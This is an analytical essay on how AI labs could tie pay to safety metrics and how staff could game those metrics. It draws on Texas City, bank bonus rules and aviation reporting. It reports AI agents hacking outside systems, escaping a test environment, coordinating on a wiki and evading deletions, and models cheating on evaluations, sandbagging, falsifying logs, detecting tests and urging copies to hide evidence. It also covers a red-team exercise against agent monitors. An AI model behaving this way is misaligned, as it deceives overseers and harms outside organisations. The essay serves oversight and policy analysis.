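Reviews influence bonuses at Microsoft, but the company didn't specify how much the new priority could change anyone's pay. A week before the memo, it had announced a special cash award worth an extra 10 to 25 percent of employees' annual bonuses, for the financial year in which the review board had criticised its security. The award was a separate decision, and most employees had nothing to do with the breaches. But staff would have learned more from the award than from the memo about whether security affected their pay.

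Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* later reported that every employee had the security priority and that 50,000 had taken part in the company's security training. These figures show that the policy reached people, but not whether it led engineers to fix more weaknesses or delay more products.

In November 2026 the head of Microsoft's Azure announced extra stock awards for employees with the highest performance ratings and formal talks with managers for those who fell short, according to Mint's *Microsoft overhauls Azure compensation model*. The awards give Azure's engineers more reason to spend time on security if it counts for a lot in those ratings, but less if managers give the top ratings mainly for new products and sales.

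## How could AI safety metrics be gamed?

A lab that wanted to tie pay to the safety of its models would probably start with numbers it can already collect, such as incident counts, scores on safety benchmarks, the share of harmful requests its models refuse, evaluations finished before each launch, findings about capability thresholds, or the share of safety fixes closed on time. Staff could improve any of these numbers without making a model safer. As at Texas City, they could neglect whatever isn't measured, leave problems unreported, move events into a milder category, or complete required tasks only as a formality.

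In several cases from 2025 and 2026, safety metrics changed with how people defined, tested or searched for what they were measuring. None of these cases shows that pay was the reason, since no lab is known to tie pay to these metrics.

### Incident counts

Most of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 involved agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing things their developers had not intended, such as breaking into other organisations' computers. Suppose a lab has 40 such incidents in a quarter and offers its safety team a bonus for cutting the number to 20. The next quarter, the team prevents 5, so 35 happen, but it decides that 15 of those are too minor to count and reports 20.

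The team has hit its target, but the real number of incidents fell by 12.5 percent instead of 50 percent. If the bonus is $100,000, the lab thinks it paid $5,000 for each incident prevented, but it actually paid $20,000.

Nobody on the team has to lie. Some of the 15 may really be trivial, just as some sprained wrists don't belong on an injury log. But both quarters need to be counted by the same rule. Under the old definition, incidents fell from 40 to 35, or 12.5 percent. If the first quarter also included 15 minor incidents, the new definition gives a fall from 25 to 20, or 20 percent. Both are much smaller than the 50 percent fall from 40 to 20, but outsiders can't calculate either one if the lab publishes only those two totals.

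The team will also tend to choose the 5 easiest to prevent. An agent that sends an unwanted email counts as much as one that attacks a hospital's network, just as a death raised BP's injury rate no more than a minor injury did.

A count of incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then reviewed its records back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data.

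The search raised the count without making the models any more dangerous, so a team with a bonus for a low count would have a strong reason not to search. METR (2026), in a post about its tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found it reassuring that OpenAI monitored its internal use of models closely enough to find incidents, and that it had shared them. A bonus for fewer incidents would penalise both the monitoring and the sharing.

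Outside reviewers can correct a low count only if the lab lets them look widely enough. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI brought in three outside researchers after the Hugging Face breach but set the terms of the review itself. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It covered roughly the week of the breach, so it could not have caught an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks but did not discuss it publicly until journalists reported it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Reuters attributed the silence to executives' struggle with the Hugging Face affair.

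### The Australian breach

Another of OpenAI's incidents shows how much judgement goes into deciding what happened and when. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes its dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent inside OpenAI that was researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

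OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days, so Australian officials were responsible for some of the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still blamed the company, saying "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

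OpenAI's email reported a "security vulnerability", which is a weakness in somebody else's system, rather than a breach by OpenAI's own agent. OpenAI did explain that a model had read internal files and written a test file on the server, and said it had found no sign that the model had reached patients' records. Staff at Texas City made a similar choice when they recorded clouds of flammable vapour as environmental releases. In both cases people reported the event, but under a heading that made it look like a smaller problem of a different kind.

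Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that staff had seen the breach as a "technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'* (Dar, 2026). He also said the company had wanted more facts before it spoke to anyone affected. There is no evidence that anybody's pay affected the delay. But the breach happened in the second quarter and OpenAI recorded and reported it in the third, so if bonuses had depended on a quarterly count, a manager could have chosen which quarter's bonus it reduced.

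### Scores on safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a standard set of tests, such as scenarios in which a model could lie or break a rule to finish its task. Staff can raise the score by training the model on similar scenarios, much as the contractors in Texarkana taught children the answers to their test. This training may improve how the model handles the scenarios in the benchmark without improving how it handles others. Staff can also run several benchmarks and publicise the one on which the model does best.

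The score can be misleading even if the staff are honest, because models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will score well but may behave badly once people are using it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model judged which of 746 transcripts were tests. Of these, 413 were tests and 333 were real conversations or coding sessions. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. The problem is therefore probably growing, though the study measured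 whether models can sort transcripts when asked, which doesn't prove that they think about it unprompted or act on it.

There is some evidence that they do both. Li and colleagues recount Anthropic's finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent over its training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a similar finding about OpenAI's o3 in September 2025, and OpenAI gave more detail in March 2026. During a part of o3's training that aimed only at improving its abilities, the share of safety tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although that part of the training included no safety tests.

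Anthropic also altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to mention being tested. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), the change in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios built to tempt it. The model's ordinary results had probably made it look somewhat safer than it was, but the size of the difference is uncertain because altering internal activity can have side effects.

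A lab might respond by paying staff to reduce evaluation awareness, but that measure is just as easy to game. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internals are open to researchers, and in all six they could tell tests from real requests by looking at the model's internal activity. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no sign that it knew it was being tested, and such signs were hardly more likely in answers to the requests that looked most test-like internally. Staff could therefore train a model to stop mentioning tests without removing its ability to recognise them.

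The score also depends on which question is used. Li and colleagues found that a question that draws out one model's awareness well can do little better than chance with another. A team that wanted a low score could keep a question that suited someone else's model, perhaps without realizing it.

### The share of harmful requests refused

A lab can test a model on a list of harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a scam, and report the percentage it refuses. The easiest way to raise that percentage is to change the list. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 requests, or 90 percent. The lab then adds 1,000 crude requests that any recent model would refuse. The model now refuses 1,900 of 2,000, or 95 percent, but still answers the same 100 harmful requests.

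The lab could also raise its score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. No lab would go as far as a model that refuses everything, which would score 100 percent and be useless, but a nurse who asks about a lethal dose may get no answer. Measuring how often the model wrongly refuses harmless requests would reveal this, provided the lab also has a reason to keep that rate low, which its customers will usually give it.

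The largest weakness of a refusal rate is that it measures only responses to harmful requests. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was working on a harmless question about public spending, so a perfect refusal rate would not have stopped it. It was also an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a rate measured on those models would not have applied to it. Similarly, the Texas City refinery had a good injury rate while nobody was properly watching one of its towers.

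### Evaluations finished before launch

Labs test new models for dangerous abilities before release. If a bonus depends on finishing all of these tests by the launch date, staff can run each for a day instead of a week, or make fewer attempts at the hardest tasks. They can also plan fewer tests. A team that finishes 12 of 20 planned tests scores 60 percent, but it would score 100 percent if it had planned only 12. Workers at Texas City ticked off safety checks they had not done, but lab staff using these methods would have done every item on their list, so an auditor who only compared the list with the records would find nothing wrong.

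A completed evaluation may also fail to answer its question. METR completed an independent evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and published the results, which would satisfy a bonus scheme that rewards completed evaluations. But METR said that none of its measurements of how long a task the model could manage were robust. It also said that tests before release cannot establish whether a model is merely learning to evade its developers' monitoring, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

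Sometimes an evaluator is most useful when it refuses to give a result. Heidari and colleagues mention a document that Anthropic published in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned. The model had so often said that it was being tested that the evaluator thought the results would be unreliable. Under a bonus scheme that pays for completed evaluations, this would count as a failure, and a manager would have reason to hire a less careful evaluator next time.

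The terms of an outside evaluation also matter. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR said it had not changed its conclusions in response. But because OpenAI could legally block conclusions that relied on confidential information, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Findings about capability thresholds

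Evaluators who own shares in a lab already have a financial incentive to find that a model falls short of a capability threshold. A bonus for keeping releases on schedule would strengthen that incentive, while a bonus for each threshold they find a model has crossed would encourage them to exaggerate its capabilities.

Some AI companies word their safety thresholds so loosely that two careful people can reach opposite findings from the same results. OpenAI's policy sets its "High" level for biological and chemical weapons at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, which means help beyond what the novice could get from tools that existed in 2021. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they give it "important flexibility". Both quotations come from METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, which also found that xAI and Magic relied more heavily on numerical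 results than most of the others. Judgement is hard to avoid because nobody knows what test score corresponds to a usable weapon.

Evaluators can also get different results depending on how hard they try. Suppose a lab decides that a model crosses a threshold if it succeeds at a dangerous task 20 percent of the time. With simple instructions the model succeeds in 8 percent of attempts, but with better tools and two weeks of work on the instructions it succeeds in 30 percent. An evaluator who stops early would correctly report 8 percent but wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold. METR found that seven of the twelve companies had committed in their policies to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing.

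METR's own estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is the clearest example of a result that depends on one decision, in this case how to score cheating. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to mark it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer.

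| How METR scored attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same model doing the same tasks, yet the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work. There is also a case for counting it as success, since finding a hidden answer takes skill, possibly a dangerous one. Leaving the attempts out isn't neutral, because it left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most.

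If a lab set its threshold at 100 hours, whether the model had crossed it would depend only on the scoring rule. METR published all three figures and used other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. There is no sign that anyone's pay depended on the result. But an evaluator inside a lab with a bonus at stake could have picked one row of the table and defended it honestly.

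### Fixes closed on time

The Texas City refinery left most of the fixes from its safety investigations undone, so an AI lab might well want to tie bonuses to a high action-item closure rate. Staff could raise the rate by doing each fix less thoroughly, as Hopkins warned. They could also set later due dates, split one difficult repair into ten easy ones, or avoid opening fixes they doubted they could finish, which would also reduce the number of problems on record.

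It is often unclear whether a fix to an AI model has worked. In one scenario, OpenAI tested whether o3 would falsify a log when it had to record readings above a permitted limit. The model misbehaved in 95.2 percent of runs late in the training meant to improve its abilities, and in 0.7 percent in the released version. Over the same period, the share of runs in which its written reasoning discussed how its work might be monitored or graded fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent.

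Anyone with a list of open problems would have marked that one closed, but OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only learned not to write down its reasoning about being monitored. A different scenario gave the opposite result. The model learned that a high score on a test would block its release, and the share of runs in which it underperformed on purpose rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. A closure rate would record the success in the first scenario, but it would reflect the failure in the second only if somebody had thought to test for it and put it on the list.

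The German wiki is a simpler case. When its moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June 2026, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page, according to researchers whose findings Fortune reported. Deleting the pages was a real and prompt fix, but it didn't stop the behaviour.

### What the law counts as an AI incident

An auditor can check a refinery's injury log against federal rules, but no equivalent rules exist for most incidents at AI labs. After the wiki story broke, OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misbehaviour in training, testing and use. Legal definitions in California and the European Union cover only the most serious events.

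California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. A California State Assembly summary lists four kinds: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

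The deception clause fits the events of 2026 best, but it has two limits. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This is sensible, since otherwise the labs that tested hardest would have the most to report, but it lets a lab argue about what a test was for. The deception must also take place "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", as the law firm Goodwin (2025) pointed out, and somebody at the lab has to decide whether it does. The definition of catastrophic risk has its own exclusions, including harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute, according to ETO's *California SB 53* (2025).

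The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry had criticised it for the resulting confusion. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents under Article 55. The definition refers to AI systems, meaning products, whereas Article 55 concerns the models inside them, so applying the definition to Article 55 also requires interpretation.

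| | California | EU, most powerful general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What a lab must report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Serious incidents, defined by the harm they lead to |
| Does deception by a model count without injury or damage? | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not in itself |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
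| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California's law, as published by Counsel Stack, gives labs 15 days from discovery to report an incident, so a lab can avoid triggering the deadline by not looking for incidents.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to market regulators. Its starting date is 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the article may have little effect before then. The European Commission has drafted guidance with examples of what counts as a serious incident.

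Judging by the published facts, OpenAI probably would not have had to report the Medicare breach in either place. The breach injured nobody, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached personal records. Although the agent got around the portal's defences, there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. If the breach had qualified in California, and OpenAI discovered it by 12 August, the company would have had to report it by 27 August.

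A lab that used one of these definitions for its bonuses would therefore pay out almost every quarter. Like explosions at a refinery, the incidents these laws cover are too rare for a clean record to prove much. More frequent events could make up a useful rate, but each lab writes its own definitions of those, so the team in the example that redefined 15 of the 40 incidents broke no rule.

California's law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The state will instead publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated figures, so readers will not be able to compare one lab with another. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027.

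However, fear of blame is less likely to discourage reporting in the EU than it was at Texas City. According to act legal, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### How far the refinery comparison holds

In some ways, safety metrics are harder to game at a lab than at a refinery. An agent's actions leave computer records, so OpenAI could find in August a breach that had happened in June. A refinery worker who treats a sprained wrist at home leaves no such record. Outsiders can also test the same model many times, or score the same results in three ways as METR did, while a regulator can't repeatedly restart a distillation tower to see how often it overflows. These are good reasons to expect that an honest audit could be more thorough at a lab than at a refinery.

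Records help only if somebody looks at them, and managers at Texas City did not look at the computer records of the overfilled tower. The search at OpenAI took a lot of resources and began after the attack on Hugging Face had become public.

Other differences make the warning from Texas City stronger for AI labs. An explosion is obvious to everyone nearby, whereas the owner of a hacked website may never find out about the hack. Kwon agreed with the suggestion that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. A lab risks little by hiding an incident that nobody else knows about, so a large share of any reported improvement could be false.

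An AI model that is aware of being evaluated can corrupt its own safety metrics, whereas at BP only people could corrupt the numbers. The broken gauge at Texas City misled the operators, but it gave the same reading whoever was watching. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how METR was evaluating it, and the incidents that OpenAI disclosed to METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A bonus for good scores would give lab staff less reason to find out whether a model had corrupted them. METR wrote that if future models showed much less misbehaviour, it might become more worried, because they could have learned to evade detection.

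Refineries have had enough fires and explosions for engineers to learn which smaller events precede them, which is why counting leaks makes sense. Frontier AI has no comparable record of disasters, so a lab can't yet check whether any of these six numbers falls when the risk of a catastrophe falls.

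## Which pay designs would hold up better?

A lab that can't tell which of its safety metrics track the risk of a catastrophe can at least try to make sure they are reported accurately. In the simple model of hiding, a bigger bonus increases prevention and hiding in the same proportion, so the share of the reported improvement that is false falls only when hiding becomes harder or riskier. One test of any pay design is therefore whether it makes hiding harder or riskier, or only increases the reward.

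Making hiding harder in that model, by raising k from 1 to 16, cuts the false share from 80 to 20 percent. At a bonus of 2 per unit, it also cuts what the company pays for half a unit of real prevention from 5 to 1.25, so the company could spend up to 3.75 on checking its figures and be no worse off. Even a design that makes hiding hard can leave people neglecting whatever nobody measures.

### Paying for reports

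A company can pay people for reporting problems instead of for having few of them, but combining the two payments works badly. Suppose a team earns $200 for each injury it cuts from its yearly total, and the company adds $150 for each injury reported. Hiding an injury then earns the team only $50, but so does preventing one, so the company has weakened both incentives equally. If it paid $250 a report, the team would lose $50 by preventing an injury.

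Paying for reports of hazards and near misses avoids most of this, because the person who notices a faulty gauge usually could not have prevented the fault. Someone who keeps quiet loses the payment and gets no bonus for a low count to make up for it.

The evidence for such payments is thin. OSHA recommends small rewards for pointing out hazards, but its recommendation does not show that they work. The mines that gave out trading stamps penalised concealment, but the study did not separate the penalty's effect from that of the rest of the scheme. Software companies pay outsiders "bug bounties" for finding security flaws, but these outsiders have no supervisor to fear, so their willingness to report is weak evidence of how employees would behave.

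Paying by the number of reports would bring in many trivial ones, so somebody has to judge their quality. Texas City received 1,801 near-miss reports in 2004. At two hours each, reviewing them would take about 3,600 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs, before anyone repaired anything. The repairs matter more than the payment, since people at Texas City stopped reporting when nobody acted on their reports.

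A company that pays for reports should treat a sudden fall in their number as a warning, but this works only where reports are plentiful. If a unit normally files 20 a month and its reports are independent of one another, chance alone would produce a month with nine or fewer about once in 200 months, so a manager who sees nine should ask why. BP's Carson refinery averaged three a month. Chance alone would produce a month with none about once in 20 months, so a manager there could learn little from it.

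Staff can game this design by splitting one event into several reports, or by saving some reports for a quiet month so no alarm goes off. At an AI lab, they could also have a model write hundreds of plausible reports in an afternoon. An engineer could earn money by reporting a flaw they had created. A reviewer who checks each report against the computer records would catch much of this, which again means paying for the reviewer.

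### Protecting people who report

Aviation relies on protecting people who report safety problems. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, traces the programme to the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which revealed that people in the industry were not sharing information.

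The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a system in which anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can send a safety report to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA stamps the time on the strip that identifies the sender, returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and removes any other details that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, except for reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

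The receipt is valuable if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

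Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace, the penalty is a 30-day suspension, and the FAA has a 10 percent chance of finding out by itself. A pilot who stays quiet faces an average suspension of three days. If the FAA punished pilots based on their own reports, reporting would bring the full 30 days, and few pilots would do it. With the waiver, pilots who report face no suspension, while those who stay quiet still face an average of three days. An amnesty for everyone would remove the reason to report, because a silent pilot would be just as safe. The programme passes the test because it protects only pilots who report.

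AOPA says that pilots often file reports to get the waiver. This probably tilts the reports towards mistakes that a controller might have seen, rather than those nobody else could know about, but it doesn't make them false. The FAA says that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

A lab would find it harder to copy the anonymity. Thousands of pilots might make the same mistake, but perhaps only a dozen people know that an agent misbehaved in a particular training run, so the details of a report could identify its author. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a related scheme for whole companies, in which developers would report incidents and near misses to government, independent experts and one another. Only developers that contribute would receive the others' reports, which gives companies a non-financial reason to join.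 A company could still keep its access by reporting only trivial incidents.

Illinois has gone furthest in law. Its frontier AI law, enacted in 2026, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to officers and directors (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The monthly updates address a problem workers described at Texas City, where reports seemed to disappear. But the company itself receives the reports, so the process lacks the separation that NASA provides.

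The need for that separation became clearer in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quoted the company as saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, staff who believe Balesni will weigh the risk of losing their jobs against any bonus for reporting.

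### Checking the figures from outside

An outside check directly increases the risk of hiding an event, but it has to use a second source because the log won't show what somebody left out. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti used medical claims to find how many injuries were missing from construction companies' logs. At an AI lab, the second source would be the stored records of what agents did.

The auditor doesn't have to read every record. If a team has left five incidents off its list and the auditor examines a random 10 percent of the records, the chance of finding at least one is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). At 30 percent it is 83 percent. These figures assume that the auditor recognises an incident on seeing it and that the records are complete, and neither is certain at a lab. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood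 Research, another non-profit, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the same month METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and urged labs to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

Companies can also game an audit by choosing a friendly auditor. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules remove the crudest incentive to favor the developer, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract, as financial auditors do.

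### A minimum standard before any bonus

In a weighted scheme such as BP's, a manager who did badly on safety could make up for it by cutting costs. A company can prevent that by paying no bonus unless the site meets a minimum standard, such as having no more than five overdue safety inspections.

A minimum standard does badly on this test because one lie can earn the whole bonus. Suppose a manager gets $50,000 if no more than five inspections are overdue, and six are. Falsely recording one as done earns the $50,000. If the scheme instead took away $1,000 for each overdue inspection, the same lie would earn $1,000. A minimum standard also has no effect on managers far from the limit. One with three overdue inspections gains nothing by finishing them, and one with forty has already lost the bonus and may as well spend the inspection money elsewhere.

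The company also has to keep the standard when people miss it. Texas City had completed a third of the fixes from its process safety investigations by the end of 2004, so a rule requiring 90 percent completion would have left every manager there without a bonus. BP's refining executives in London, who approved the payouts, would then have faced strong pressure to lower the standard.

The design works better if the people who want the bonus can't produce the evidence themselves. A lab could withhold bonuses from the executives who set release dates unless outside evaluators confirmed that they had received all the records they asked for. An outsider's confirmation is much harder to fake than a completed inspection. But the evaluators would then control other people's bonuses, and a lab that picks its own evaluators could pick more accommodating ones the next year.

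### Holding pay back for years

Banks have the longest experience with deferred pay, which the employer holds back for years, and clawback, which lets it recover money it has already paid. British regulators require both because they think reckless bonuses contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The rules apply to "material risk takers", the employees whose work significantly affects how much risk a bank runs.

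In October 2025 the regulators cut the longest wait for a full bonus from eight years to four, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). The eight years consisted of seven years of deferral and up to a year in which bankers couldn't sell the shares they received. The most senior bankers can now receive the first part of a bonus after one year instead of three. Banks must now defer 40 percent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 percent of anything above that, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). A banker with a £1 million bonus now has to wait for £468,000 of it, down from £600,000.

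Deferring bonuses discourages people from hiding problems because there is more time for a problem to come to light before the bonus is fully paid. Suppose a hidden problem has a 10 percent chance of being discovered each year, and the bank then cancels whatever it hasn't paid. If it pays the deferred bonus in equal instalments from the third year to the seventh, as the old rules allowed for the best-paid senior managers, someone hiding a problem loses 40 percent of it on average. With instalments from the first year to the fourth, the average loss is 23 percent, so in this example the reform removed almost half of the deterrent.

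The regulators believe that four years still gives banks enough time to spot problems. They also had a good reason to shorten the wait, because banks had been moving pay from bonuses into salaries, which they can't cut as easily when somebody turns out to have been at fault. A deferral rule that is too strict therefore leaves banks with less pay they can easily cut. The rules can only deter people who expect their employer to use them, and the Bank of England's announcement included no figures on how often banks had cut deferred bonuses.

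The grounds for cancelling deferred pay matter more than how long it is deferred. The Bank of England describes bonuses as easy to reduce if a banker made poor decisions or if the bank's results get worse. Both conditions give bankers a reason to keep a problem quiet until the last instalment arrives. Cancelling pay because an incident happened increases the reward for hiding it. Companies that want honest reports should instead cancel pay only when somebody conceals an incident, which penalizes hiding without penalizing honest employees. They should also say in advance that people who report their own mistakes keep their money.

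AI labs already defer a lot of pay through vesting. A lab could cancel the unvested shares of anyone who deliberately hid an incident or a dangerous test result. That would put far more money at stake than a safety bonus is likely to. The shares would still reward staff for releasing models, so the clause wouldn't discourage them from rushing.

Employees could avoid the clause by selling early or moving to a competitor without one. A lab would also need a fair way to decide who concealed something. The delay in reporting the Medicare breach, for example, involved security staff, executives and Australian officials, and a lawyer could argue for any of them. Managers could also threaten to use the clause against people who only misjudged an incident, which would bring back the fear of blame.

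### Judgement without a metric

A board or a manager can also decide on pay without a numerical safety target. Nobody can then move an incident into a milder category to reach a target, and a reviewer can credit a manager who delayed a release because of a worrying result.

This removes the reward for a good number but does not make hiding problems riskier. If a reviewer marks people down for reporting bad news, staff will hide it from the reviewer instead of leaving it off a log. They can also put effort into looking careful, which may be rewarded if directors judge mainly by activity, as Microsoft's directors seem to have done when scoring Satya Nadella on security.

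Reviews take senior people's time, and employees may find them arbitrary. Reviews are most useful when the reviewer has information that the employee doesn't control, such as incident records or an outside evaluator's report. The reviewer should also have nothing to gain from the release.

### Should companies take safety out of pay altogether?

All these designs are complicated, and some leaders in dangerous industries have concluded that it would be simpler to stop paying for safety. Most of the aviation and nuclear companies in Chadwick-Jones's study didn't pay for safety results. But if a lab removed its safety bonus and kept paying people for shipping products, their pay would no longer depend on safety at all. Hopkins and Maslen had a similar worry.

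The two-task model shows that the objection is correct but incomplete. Suppose a researcher divides the week's extra hours between product work, p, and safety work, q. Each hour of one makes the other more tiring, so one more hour of product work takes p + q/2 in effort, and one more hour of safety work takes q + p/2. The researcher adds hours to each until the effort of one more hour equals the reward for it. The rewards below include pay and, for safety work, the researcher's own wish to do it well, which is worth 7.

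| Scheme | Reward for an hour of product work | Reward for an hour of safety work | Product hours | Safety hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bonus and a safety bonus of 2 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Product bonus only | 12 | 7 | 11.3 | 1.3 |
| Smaller product bonus only | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Removing the safety bonus cuts safety work by two-thirds. Cutting the product bonus as well brings safety work back to four hours, and the lab no longer needs a safety metric that staff could game. However, product work falls by four hours, or 40 percent. The numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the researcher caring about safety. A researcher who doesn't would do no safety work in the last two rows.

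A lab racing for customers is unlikely to accept that trade-off for its whole staff, and a rival could hire away the people who wanted the bigger bonus. The lab could accept it for the few people whose judgement can stop a release, as in the proposal to pay evaluators in cash instead of shares. The objection is stronger for everyone else. A modest safety reward that managers decide by judgement and outsiders check is probably better than none as long as the equity stays in place.

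Aviation and nuclear power may also do without safety bonuses because strict regulators already make neglect expensive. AI labs don't have that substitute yet.

### What outsiders check at AI labs

Nearly every design above depends on someone outside the chain of command seeing the records. Labs and governments promised much of this access in late 2026.

| Check | Status | What outsiders examine | Main limit |
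|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff working there as of October 2026 | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreements signed on 16 November 2026 | Selected models, training runs, tests and monitoring | Short pilots with an agreed scope |
| White House accord | Six companies signed on 29 September 2026 | Whether the company's controls and monitoring work | Voluntary |
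| Illinois law | Yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | The public receives a redacted report |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives an outside evaluator the deepest access. METR's staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which reviews bioweapons risk, needs approval before it publishes.

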